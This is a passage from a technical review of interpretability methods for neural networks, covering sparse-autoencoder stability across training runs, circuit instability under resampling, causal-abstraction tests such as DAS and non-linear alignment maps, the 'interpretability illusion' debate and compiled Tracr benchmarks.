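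The last row is harder to explain because it concerns the same layer of the same model as the three rows above it. The stricter rule doesn't fully explain the difference, since fewer than 10% of latents matched even on the decoder alone. The SAEs in the last row had twice as many latents, and the training recipes presumably differed in other ways. A stability figure therefore reflects the SAE recipe as much as the language model.

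Shared training conditions can also inflate agreement. Paulo and Belrose trained every seed on the same data in the same order, as did Lim and colleagues, who say this probably makes the runs easier to match. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had started every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same seed, so latents that match across that collection may match partly for that reason.

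### Similar scores from different latents

SAEs can perform similarly on benchmarks without having the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The study varied the amount of data rather than the seed, but the comparison of latents works the same way.

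For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2.2% of latents passed the strict rule at 5 million tokens, and 28.9% at 50 million. Many SAEBench scores were already close to those of the reference SAE. In one ReLU configuration, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.657 on RAVEL and the reference scored 0.641. So a good RAVEL score doesn't depend on one particular set of latents.

At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder selected the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK latents, though few of those pairs were similar enough to pass. Ghosh and colleagues read this as a sign that recognisable counterparts emerge early, but the SAEs may simply have started from the same random weights. In two of their three published examples of matched ReLU latents, both latents have the same index in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

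### The case for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that consistency between runs should be a standard criterion for evaluating SAEs. Science requires reproducibility, and others will find it hard to check a circuit built from latents that do not reappear in the next run. Consistency also saves work, because researchers can reuse their descriptions of latents instead of writing new ones for every SAE. Steering, unlearning and bias removal also presuppose that the latent being edited is well defined.

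Some researchers, including Paulo and Belrose, think an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the network's true features. Song and colleagues answer that such a division is more useful if its parts are stable. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds and describing SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several, which is compatible with both views.

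Song and colleagues propose measuring stability by the MCC between pairs of runs (*pairwise MCC*). The best configurations of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. Song and colleagues chose these configurations for their high agreement, so 0.80 is attainable but not necessarily typical. Agreement was much higher for common latents, with an average similarity of 0.96 in the most frequent group and 0.51 in the rarest. Similar directions also tended to have similar descriptions. A language model rated the similarity of paired descriptions from 1 to 10, and its ratings averaged 8.3 for the pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 for those with the least similar.

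Their main argument that agreement indicates correctness comes from synthetic data, where they could compare TopK SAEs both with each other and with the true features:

| Setting | Latents | True features | MCC with the truth | MCC between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched size | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| Too many latents | 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too few latents | 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

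Agreement never exceeded recovery by much, so Song and colleagues treat it as a practical lower bound on recovery. In the second row, the low agreement understates recovery because extra latents can fit the same feature in several ways, and because the comparison between runs counts all 160 latents while the comparison with the truth uses only the best 80.

The matched setting also included a ReLU SAE, whose recovery was 0.63 and whose agreement ended at a similar value. Both values may be close to chance, so they may add little evidence that the two measures move together. The data had only eight dimensions, and by a rough calculation, 16 random directions would score around 0.6 against the true ones. Two random dictionaries would agree with each other about as well.

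In a null test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable group almost disappeared, but many latents still had high-scoring descriptions, so stability passed the test and automated interpretability failed it. A large stable group is thus some evidence that an SAE has picked up structure from the trained network.

### When agreement implies recovery

Song and colleagues support their position with a theorem from dictionary learning. Suppose two dictionaries both reconstruct the data exactly with at most $k$ active latents per input. Suppose also that both satisfy the *spark condition*, which means that different combinations of at most $k$ latents never produce the same activation. If the data include a sufficiently rich set of examples, the two dictionaries must be identical except for the order and scale of their latents. If the true dictionary meets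 the same conditions, any SAE that meets them has recovered it.

The theorem constructs a rich enough set with

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

examples, where $n$ is the number of latents. For 16 latents with three active, that is 940,800, compared with the 50,000 examples in the experiment. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, it is about $10^{363}$. Smaller sets may be enough, as the success of TopK suggests, but the theorem as stated can't guarantee anything about an SAE for a language model.

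No dataset, however large, can contain the required set of examples if a child feature never occurs without its parent, because the true and merged dictionaries both fit every example.

A short calculation shows what has to be true for agreement to track recovery. Suppose two runs each learn a direction that has a similarity $a$ with the true direction $d$:

$$\hat d_1 = a\,d + \sqrt{1 - a^2}\,e_1, \qquad \hat d_2 = a\,d + \sqrt{1 - a^2}\,e_2.$$

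Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ have length 1 and point in the directions of the two errors, perpendicular to $d$. The similarity between the runs is then

$$\hat d_1 \cdot \hat d_2 = a^2 + (1 - a^2)\,(e_1 \cdot e_2).$$

If the errors are unrelated, $e_1 \cdot e_2$ is near zero and the agreement between runs is about $a^2$. In that case agreement is lower than $a$, so high agreement implies good recovery. In the setting with too few latents, $a = 0.75$ gives an agreement of 0.56, close to the measured 0.60. But if every run makes the same error, $e_1 \cdot e_2 = 1$ and the runs agree perfectly whatever $a$ is.

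In the experiments in the table, the generator chose the active features at random, so nothing pushed all the runs towards the same error. But features in language are correlated and hierarchical, and these conditions produce absorption and hedging in every run.

### Signs of shared error in language models

Several results suggest that choosing SAEs by stability could favour errors that all training runs share. Nobody can prove that a particular latent in a language model is such an error, because that would require knowing the ground truth.

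Gerasimov and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs were by far the most stable of the designs they compared, with 0.3% of latents unstable compared with 10% for TopK at a similar L0. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more stable than TopK. Yet Karvonen and colleagues found the most absorption in ReLU SAEs after improving how those SAEs were trained. These measurements come from different models, and Song and colleagues found TopK more stable than ReLU on Pythia-160M, where many latents in their ReLU SAEs rarely fired. Still, a penalty that leads every run to the same absorbed latents would produce both high stability and high absorption.

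Choosing $k$ by stability raises a similar problem. In language models, Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found that agreement fell as $k$ rose over the ranges they tested, whereas Song and colleagues expect it to peak at the right sparsity. For GPT-2, the stable share fell from 62% at $k = 32$ to 50% at $k = 80$. A researcher who chose $k$ by stability would therefore choose the smallest value tested, even though too small a value makes latents mix features.

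Lim and colleagues tried to predict which latents are stable from a single run. The best single predictor was *neighbor crowding*, the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Ranking latents by crowding placed a random stable latent above a random unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for ranking by firing frequency. More crowded latents were more likely to be stable. The researchers had expected the reverse, since crowded regions seem to leave more room for different solutions.

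They suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that many latents represent in every run. That may be right, since related concepts such as "dog" and "golden retriever" should lie close together. But latents also crowd together when they have all absorbed some of the same feature, which is why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use overlap between latents as a sign of mixing. Crowding alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

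Agreement between runs can also rise because the SAE has fewer live latents. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the SAE's squared weights and raised the strictly shared fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35%. In the one setting where they report the count, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents stayed alive. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size. The penalty also roughly doubled the success rate of steering, from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, they could count only latents with a valid description, and more than a third of the live latents sampled after the penalty had none.

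### Different latents, same subspace

Disagreement between runs is also ambiguous, because two SAEs can represent the same plane with different latents. Suppose a network represents some quantity as a point in a plane. One SAE might have three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might have latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each set can build any point in the plane from non-negative amounts of two latents. But the closest latents in the two runs are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is only 0.5 and none of them counts as shared.

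An interchange intervention on the whole plane would still give the same result in both runs. DAS changes the activation through the matrix $RR^\top$, which depends only on the subspace, not on which perpendicular directions within it make up $R$. The claim that this plane carries the variable can be correct and reproducible even when no claim about the individual latents is.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with 80 ordinary features in 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run. The latents for the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time, although together they covered a similar subspace in each run.

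On GPT-2, the researchers collected the unstable latents of each run and found the directions along which they varied most. These directions from one run also described the unstable latents of the other runs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one run worked almost as well on another, so these latents come from a consistent part of the space.

The unstable latents effectively occupied about 60% of the dimensions, though, or some 460 of 768. A random subspace of that size would capture 60% of the squared length of an average vector, so some of the overlap is expected by chance. A plane that carries one known variable would be much stronger evidence than a region of several hundred dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

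Unstable latents also mattered less to the network. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The experimenters removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for this difference, but removing the unstable ones still damaged reconstruction and text prediction much less. About 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a "substring", as in words that start with "Tro", compared with 11% for stable latents.

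Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied causal effects across seeds in much smaller networks. They trained networks to solve six differential equations, with three seeds for each equation and three SAEs for each network. For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of a shock wave, they found the latent that tracked it best and removed that latent's contribution from the network's hidden state. The resulting change in the solution was 1.2 to 4.2 times more concentrated in space and time than when they removed components found by two standard methods, principal component analysis and ICA.

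The procedure selects the best latent afresh in each SAE, so the finding could hold across seeds even if no individual latent reappeared. It is weaker evidence about mechanism than it sounds. The SAE reads the network's last hidden layer, and the output is a linear function of that layer. If removing latent $k$ subtracts $\alpha z_k d_k$ from the hidden state, the output changes by

$$\Delta u = -\alpha\, z_k\,(W_{\mathrm{out}}\, d_k).$$

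For an output with one component, the term in brackets is a fixed number, so the change occurs only where the latent fires. SAE training already favours latents that fire in few places. The same test would be more informative at an earlier layer, where further computation follows the intervention.

### Circuits under resampled data

Circuits raise the same question, except that here the random element is usually the choice of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. For an input $x$ and a counterfactual $x'$, the score of edge $e$ is the change in the output when only that edge takes its counterfactual value:

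$$S(e, x, x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big).$$

Here $M_e(x)$ is the value the edge carries on input $x$, and $Y$ is a measure of the output, such as the difference between two logits. Methods usually average these scores over a dataset before ranking the edges.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, and repeated the whole procedure on each. In other tests they paraphrased the prompts or changed the kind of counterfactual, the way of averaging and the method of estimating scores. They used indirect object identification and two other standard tasks, on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To compare two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, they used the *Jaccard index*:

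$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have an index of $60/140 \approx 0.43$.

The reported instability was large at every stage of circuit discovery. An edge's effect varied widely between inputs of the same task, even when it was computed exactly. Fast gradient methods such as edge attribution patching (EAP) added more noise, and the final circuits differed under nearly every kind of change.

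A network may use an edge on some prompts and not on others, so variation between inputs can occur without any error. It becomes a problem when researchers report one circuit from a small sample. If an edge has an average effect of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across inputs, the average over 100 inputs has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the effect. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error falls to 0.01. Even small errors can change which edges are selected, because two edges with nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

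More data won't make different methods agree. If one analysis patches with counterfactual prompts and another with average activations, they measure different effects, and each could converge to its own stable circuit. Both circuits may reproduce the network's behaviour well. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend routinely resampling and reporting the variation along with the circuit.

Filtering for stability can help a little, as it did on CMD for the stable-edges method in the 2025 shared task. But every resample there used the same kind of counterfactual, so any edge that can't be detected with that kind of counterfactual would be missing from all the circuits, however closely they agreed.

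## Whether intervention tests single out one mechanism

Stable results can come from an error that every run shares. Intervention tests seem to be a stronger check, but a perfect score identifies the mechanism only if no other explanation also scores perfectly. Researchers can check this by listing every possible explanation for a network with a handful of neurons, but not for a language model.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

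In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

The first search began with circuits. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork with everything else deleted, and 85 of them computed XOR without error. For each one, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate. For example, a neuron whose activation is $a + b$ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. It can be read as an OR gate if values above 0.5 count as "true", or as an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. A reading was valid if each gate's value followed from the gates before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

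The second search began with algorithms. There are 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and negation and are shallow enough for the network. Méloux and colleagues took two of them and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the formulas' intermediate values. For both, they found matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. There were 159 such matches in total, even after leaving out those that a broader match already covered.

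A small constructed network shows how two algorithms can both pass. Its first layer computes

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad t = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

The second layer computes $u = s + t + m$ and $v = m$. The output is $u - v$, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Input $(a, b)$ | $s$ | $t$ | $m$ | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
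| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One algorithm for XOR is "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$", which is $s$ OR $t$. Whatever values we swap into $s$ and $t$ from other inputs, $m$ cancels and the output is $s + t$, so the network always does what this algorithm predicts. Another algorithm is "at least one, but not both", which is $u$ AND NOT $v$. After any swap in the second layer, the output is $u - v$, which is above 0.5 only when $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 0, so this algorithm also has an IIA of 1.

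The two accounts differ on whether the network uses the fact that both inputs are 1. Changing $m$ in the first layer never affects the output, because its effects through $u$ and $v$ cancel, but changing $v$ in the second layer does, even though $v$ is a copy of $m$.

Still, each account is right about its own layer, and a description of all five neurons would include both. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Their totals therefore include both contradictory explanations and partial descriptions that could all be true. XOR is also an easy test to pass because it has only four basic inputs and two possible answers, which give a wrong account few chances to fail.

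When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

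Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity for each task. Language models are much larger but also perform far more tasks, so these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger in them. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

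### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

These searches tried to match algorithms to groups of neurons. DAS looks for directions instead, by rotating the activations before it swaps anything. The definition of causal abstraction allows more than rotations. An alignment map $\varphi$ can be any one-to-one function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. The experimenter swaps some of the new coordinates and converts the result back:

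$$h_{\text{new}} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\varphi(h_b), \varphi(h_c))\big).$$

Here $h_b$ is the activation on the original input and $h_c$ the one on the counterfactual input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on $\varphi$, any algorithm for a task is a perfect causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

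- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to assign one neuron to each variable of the algorithm in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
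- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values that occur in the network on some input, as interchange interventions do. The addition example from earlier shows the idea of the proof. The original input is $17 + 25$ and the counterfactual is $30 + 47$. Suppose $\varphi$ has two coordinates and the hypothesis assigns the first to the carry.

1. Give every activation that occurs on a real input its own code number, and write that number in both coordinates. Let $17 + 25$ become $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $30 + 47$ become $(0.2, 0.2)$. There are enough real numbers to do this for all inputs.
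2. Swap the first coordinate, which gives $(0.2, 0.1)$. No real input has this code, so the map is still free to send it anywhere. The code also identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out that the algorithm predicts 32.
3. Find an activation from which the rest of the network outputs 32, and define $\varphi^{-1}(0.2, 0.1)$ to be that activation.

If the hypothesis were instead that the first coordinate holds the sum of the ones digits, the predicted answer would be 37. We would then map $(0.2, 0.1)$ to an activation that produces 37, and the same network would pass the test for this hypothesis too. Infinitely many activations produce each answer, so every mixed code can have its own activation and the map stays one-to-one. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to record earlier interventions.

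The map built this way is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only needs some activation that produces each answer, so a perfect score is almost no evidence of how the network computes them. Ordinary DAS uses a rotation, which moves all points together and can't send each mixed code to its own destination, so the theorem doesn't make ordinary DAS vacuous.

Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting. It requires complete knowledge of the network and of every input. The proof doesn't guarantee that a map learned from a limited sample would work on new inputs, so they also tested learned maps.

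### Perfect scores on untrained language models

The non-linear map was a reversible neural network, which can be made more powerful by adding layers. It was compared with a rotation-like linear map and with swapping individual neurons.

One task was to judge whether two pairs both contain equal items or both contain unequal items, that is, to compute $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithms that first test the pairs for equality fell sharply in the network's third layer. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The conclusion that the results of the equality tests are easier to find in earlier layers therefore depends on assuming linearity. On networks with random weights, IIA with the most powerful map still exceeded 80%.

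A third algorithm, which stores the first item, stayed near 50% with every map. The item's identity seems to be present in the activations, so Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small to fit the algorithm. A trained map, even a powerful one, may therefore fail to fit a hypothesis, although by the theorem some map would fit it.

The next experiment used the indirect object identification (IOI) task in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear, and uses it to choose the answer. The non-linear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because the untrained models cannot do the task. The map also aligned the algorithm, but less accurately, with the two smallest trained models,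 which never learn the task.

A random transformer can produce this result because its activations still vary with the names and their order. The map can learn to detect those differences and choose an activation that yields the desired name, in which case the map, rather than the model, has learned to solve the task.

As training progressed, simpler maps could score well. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The linear maps' score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

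That pattern is some evidence that a high linear score depends on what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues say it makes them lean towards thinking that the model represents this variable linearly, but they could not formalise this intuition. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the map may itself have learned part of the task.

They call this choice the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A linear map may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but an unrestricted map can find variables the network doesn't have. They know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map.

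### Better recovery or a more permissive map?

The same question arises for the best scores on MIB's variable track. In the 2025 shared task, one team entered two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small MLP, and the other only through tanh, which maps each value to between −1 and 1. The table gives Arad and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1 as mean IIA across layers in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

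| Variable | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with an MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Position of the answer | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Answer token | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The gains are large for facts about cities, small for multiple-choice questions and absent for the carry. If extra flexibility alone produced them, we might expect the MLP to beat tanh and the carry score to rise. Neither happened, which is weak evidence that the methods found something real in the cities task.

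Arad and colleagues say that the MLP version applies the MLP only during training. If the finished method swaps along ordinary directions, the improvement may come from a better search for those directions, and the theorem about unrestricted maps would not apply. But they also describe the method as highly expressive and cite the theorem as a reason for extra checks.

Several controls would help distinguish better recovery from a more permissive map. The most direct is to train the same featurizer on a model with random weights. If it gains 12 points over DAS there as well, the gain on the trained model is only weak evidence of what that model learned. Another is to give the featurizer a false variable, for instance by assigning each city to a continent at random. A method that recovers the model's knowledge should do much worse on the false continents than on the real ones, whereas one that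 memorises should do about equally well on both.

A further test is whether the map works on new inputs. In the IOI experiment, the non-linear map generalised to new sentences with familiar names, but its IIA was low when the training and test sets had no names in common. That suggests the map had learned particular names rather than a general variable for their order. MIB's hidden test set for IOI uses new names, but the team that entered the non-linear methods didn't submit results for that task.

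### Patching along an unused direction

Even a linear map with a single direction can give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. On input $x$ the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third passes the input to the output.

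Now run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in the state from $x = 5$ along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves the third unit unchanged. The two states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$, and their components along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$. The patch adds the difference:

$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had changed to 5. Patching the third unit alone also gives 5, while patching either of the other two units alone leaves the output at 1. Patching along $v$ works because the first unit differs between the inputs and the second affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch seems to show where the network stores a variable but instead activates a pathway that is normally dormant.

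They looked for the effect in a real model by using DAS to find a direction in GPT-2 Small for the order of the names in IOI. They searched an MLP layer between the attention heads that write this information and those that read it. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. The next table gives the average reduction in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of 100% means that the difference is zero on average.

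| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer has a large effect, although replacing the whole layer has almost none. The layer has 3,072 hidden dimensions and 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions can't affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. That part has no influence of its own, so it must have supplied the difference between the inputs, as the first unit does in the small example. A similar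 check on the direction in the residual stream reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they regard that direction as a faithful representation of the variable.

They expect such directions to be common, occurring in every MLP layer between two parts of a model that communicate a feature. They suggest this is why researchers can sometimes change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

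### The reply to the illusion argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They regard the effect as a fact about how networks represent information and describe the small network as computing $x - x + x$. The direction $v$ contributes $x$ to the output, the perpendicular direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes $-x$, and the third unit contributes $x$. The first two always cancel on real inputs, and patching $v$ alone breaks the cancellation.

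Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that calling the third unit the real pathway is artificial in this example, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden state gives $v$ the third unit's role. They argue that this objection doesn't apply to GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also claim that the test for illusions rejects the third unit. They keep only the part of the third unit's direction that can affect the output, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patch along it without rescaling, which gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula assumes a direction of length 1. With the direction rescaled, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The suspicious direction $v$ then passes too, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden state and the procedure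 reduces both candidates to it. So the small example explains the effect well but can't show whether the test detects it.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The direction in the MLP layer changed only 4.2% of the answers, and they interpret an IIA that low as a failure to find the variable. When they reran the experiment, DAS reached an IIA of about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. A researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected the MLP direction without any special test.

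Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues reply that the measure can reach 50% when nothing important has happened, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair of prompts might not represent anything general. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

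The two groups largely agree about the measurements, and Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises. They disagree about what a successful patch shows. $v$ is a genuine discovery if the aim is to find directions that can control the output, but a pathway whose contribution always cancels is misleading if the aim is to describe what the network does when nobody intervenes.

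### Restricting the map and extending the tests

One response to these problems is to allow only simple maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do use non-linear codes. If that is still true, restricting the map to linear functions may exclude few of the variables that large language models encode. But linear searches are unlikely to find variables encoded non-linearly, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that these models don't have them.

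*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation using linear maps that must never lengthen a vector. This restriction should stop a map from turning a faint signal into a strong one, but the paper notes that several alignment maps can still exist between one network and one algorithm.

A linear map can still give a wrong result, as the direction $v$ already shows. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate a hypothesised variable. In one of its tasks, more flexible linear maps raised the risk of finding a spurious pathway in which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural. But pure rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility. The paper therefore recommends using expressive maps where simple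 ones fail and checking carefully for spurious pathways.

Simplicity is another possible criterion. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts it would otherwise leave out. In the XOR example, this would rule out an account that covers only $s$ and $t$, and the fuller description of all five neurons would resolve the apparent conflict. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that matching behaviour isn't enough, because a network and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions even when nothing specifies where the network represents each variable. A stricter form of causal abstraction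 divides the network's variables into separate blocks and assigns each block to at most one variable of the algorithm. Even this form doesn't establish where the network represents each variable if the experimenter can first rewrite the activations with an arbitrary map, because the map can create the blocks.

New kinds of intervention can separate explanations that predict the same result for every swap. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, one explanation is that the third unit carries $x$, and another is that the sum $h_1 + h_2$ does. If the sum carries $x$, raising the first unit to 9 from the state $(1, 0, 1)$ should change the output to 9. The output stays at 1, as expected if the third unit carries $x$.

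A different intervention supports the opposite conclusion. Adding $(1, -1, 2)$ to the same state gives $(2, -1, 3)$. The output is again 1, which now matches the sum of the first two units, while the third unit is at 3. To prefer the first test, we have to assume that the three units are separate parts that can change one at a time. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* connects the debate about linear maps to this choice of which operations on a network may count as evidence for a causal claim. In a language model, the division into layers and attention heads gives some basis for the choice, but the division into individual directions within a layer often doesn't.

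Méloux and colleagues also suggest combining many criteria, as neuroscientists do when they test a hypothesis at several levels. This helps most when the tests have different weaknesses. For example, a high IIA on new names, a low score for the same map on a random model, and agreement with the effect of patching the whole component would together be much better evidence than three IIA scores from similar prompts. They would not prove that the explanation is unique, because another one might pass all three tests.

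### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues discuss, as one option, the pragmatic view that uniqueness may not matter. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour, lets people control it or helps them make decisions. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. They apply the same view to the dispute over the illusion, since the directions that DAS finds can be useful for prediction and control even if they misdescribe the usual mechanism.

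The comparison with mechanics works only when the explanations agree on everything that matters for their use. Explanations that pass the same intervention test may agree only on the inputs and interventions in that test. The two accounts of the three-unit network both predict the output correctly on every ordinary input and every ordinary swap, but they disagree when the first unit stops tracking the input. A monitor that reads $h_1 + h_2$ would then give a false reading, even though the network would behave as before.

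Someone who wants to steer a model on familiar prompts can reasonably ignore such differences and judge an explanation by whether the steering works. Ignoring them is harder to justify when the goal is to predict a model's behavior in untested situations, where two explanations with equally good scores can lead to different predictions. Méloux and colleagues recommend stating the intended use, which helps researchers decide which further interventions to run before relying on the explanation.

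## Benchmarks on networks whose mechanism is known

Synthetic activations can't test claims about variables and connections, so researchers need a working network whose mechanism they at least partly know. They can write one by hand, train one to follow a chosen circuit, or use one they only partly understand.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. One kind of instruction changes the value at each position separately and becomes an MLP. The other kind averages values from selected positions and becomes an attention head.

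One example program computes, at each position of a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On the input "x a c x" it works in two steps:

1. An MLP writes 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages these values over all positions up to the current one, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the result of the first step, and one holds the final answer. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions, at right angles to the others, and reserves them for that variable throughout the network. We therefore know which direction represents "this token is x", what it is used for, and which component reads it, so we can tell whether a claim about features, variables or connections is true.

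Compiled networks are very different from ordinary ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024) that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and that none of its features are in superposition.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix $W$ that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and left all other weights as they were. The loss was

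$$\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2,$$

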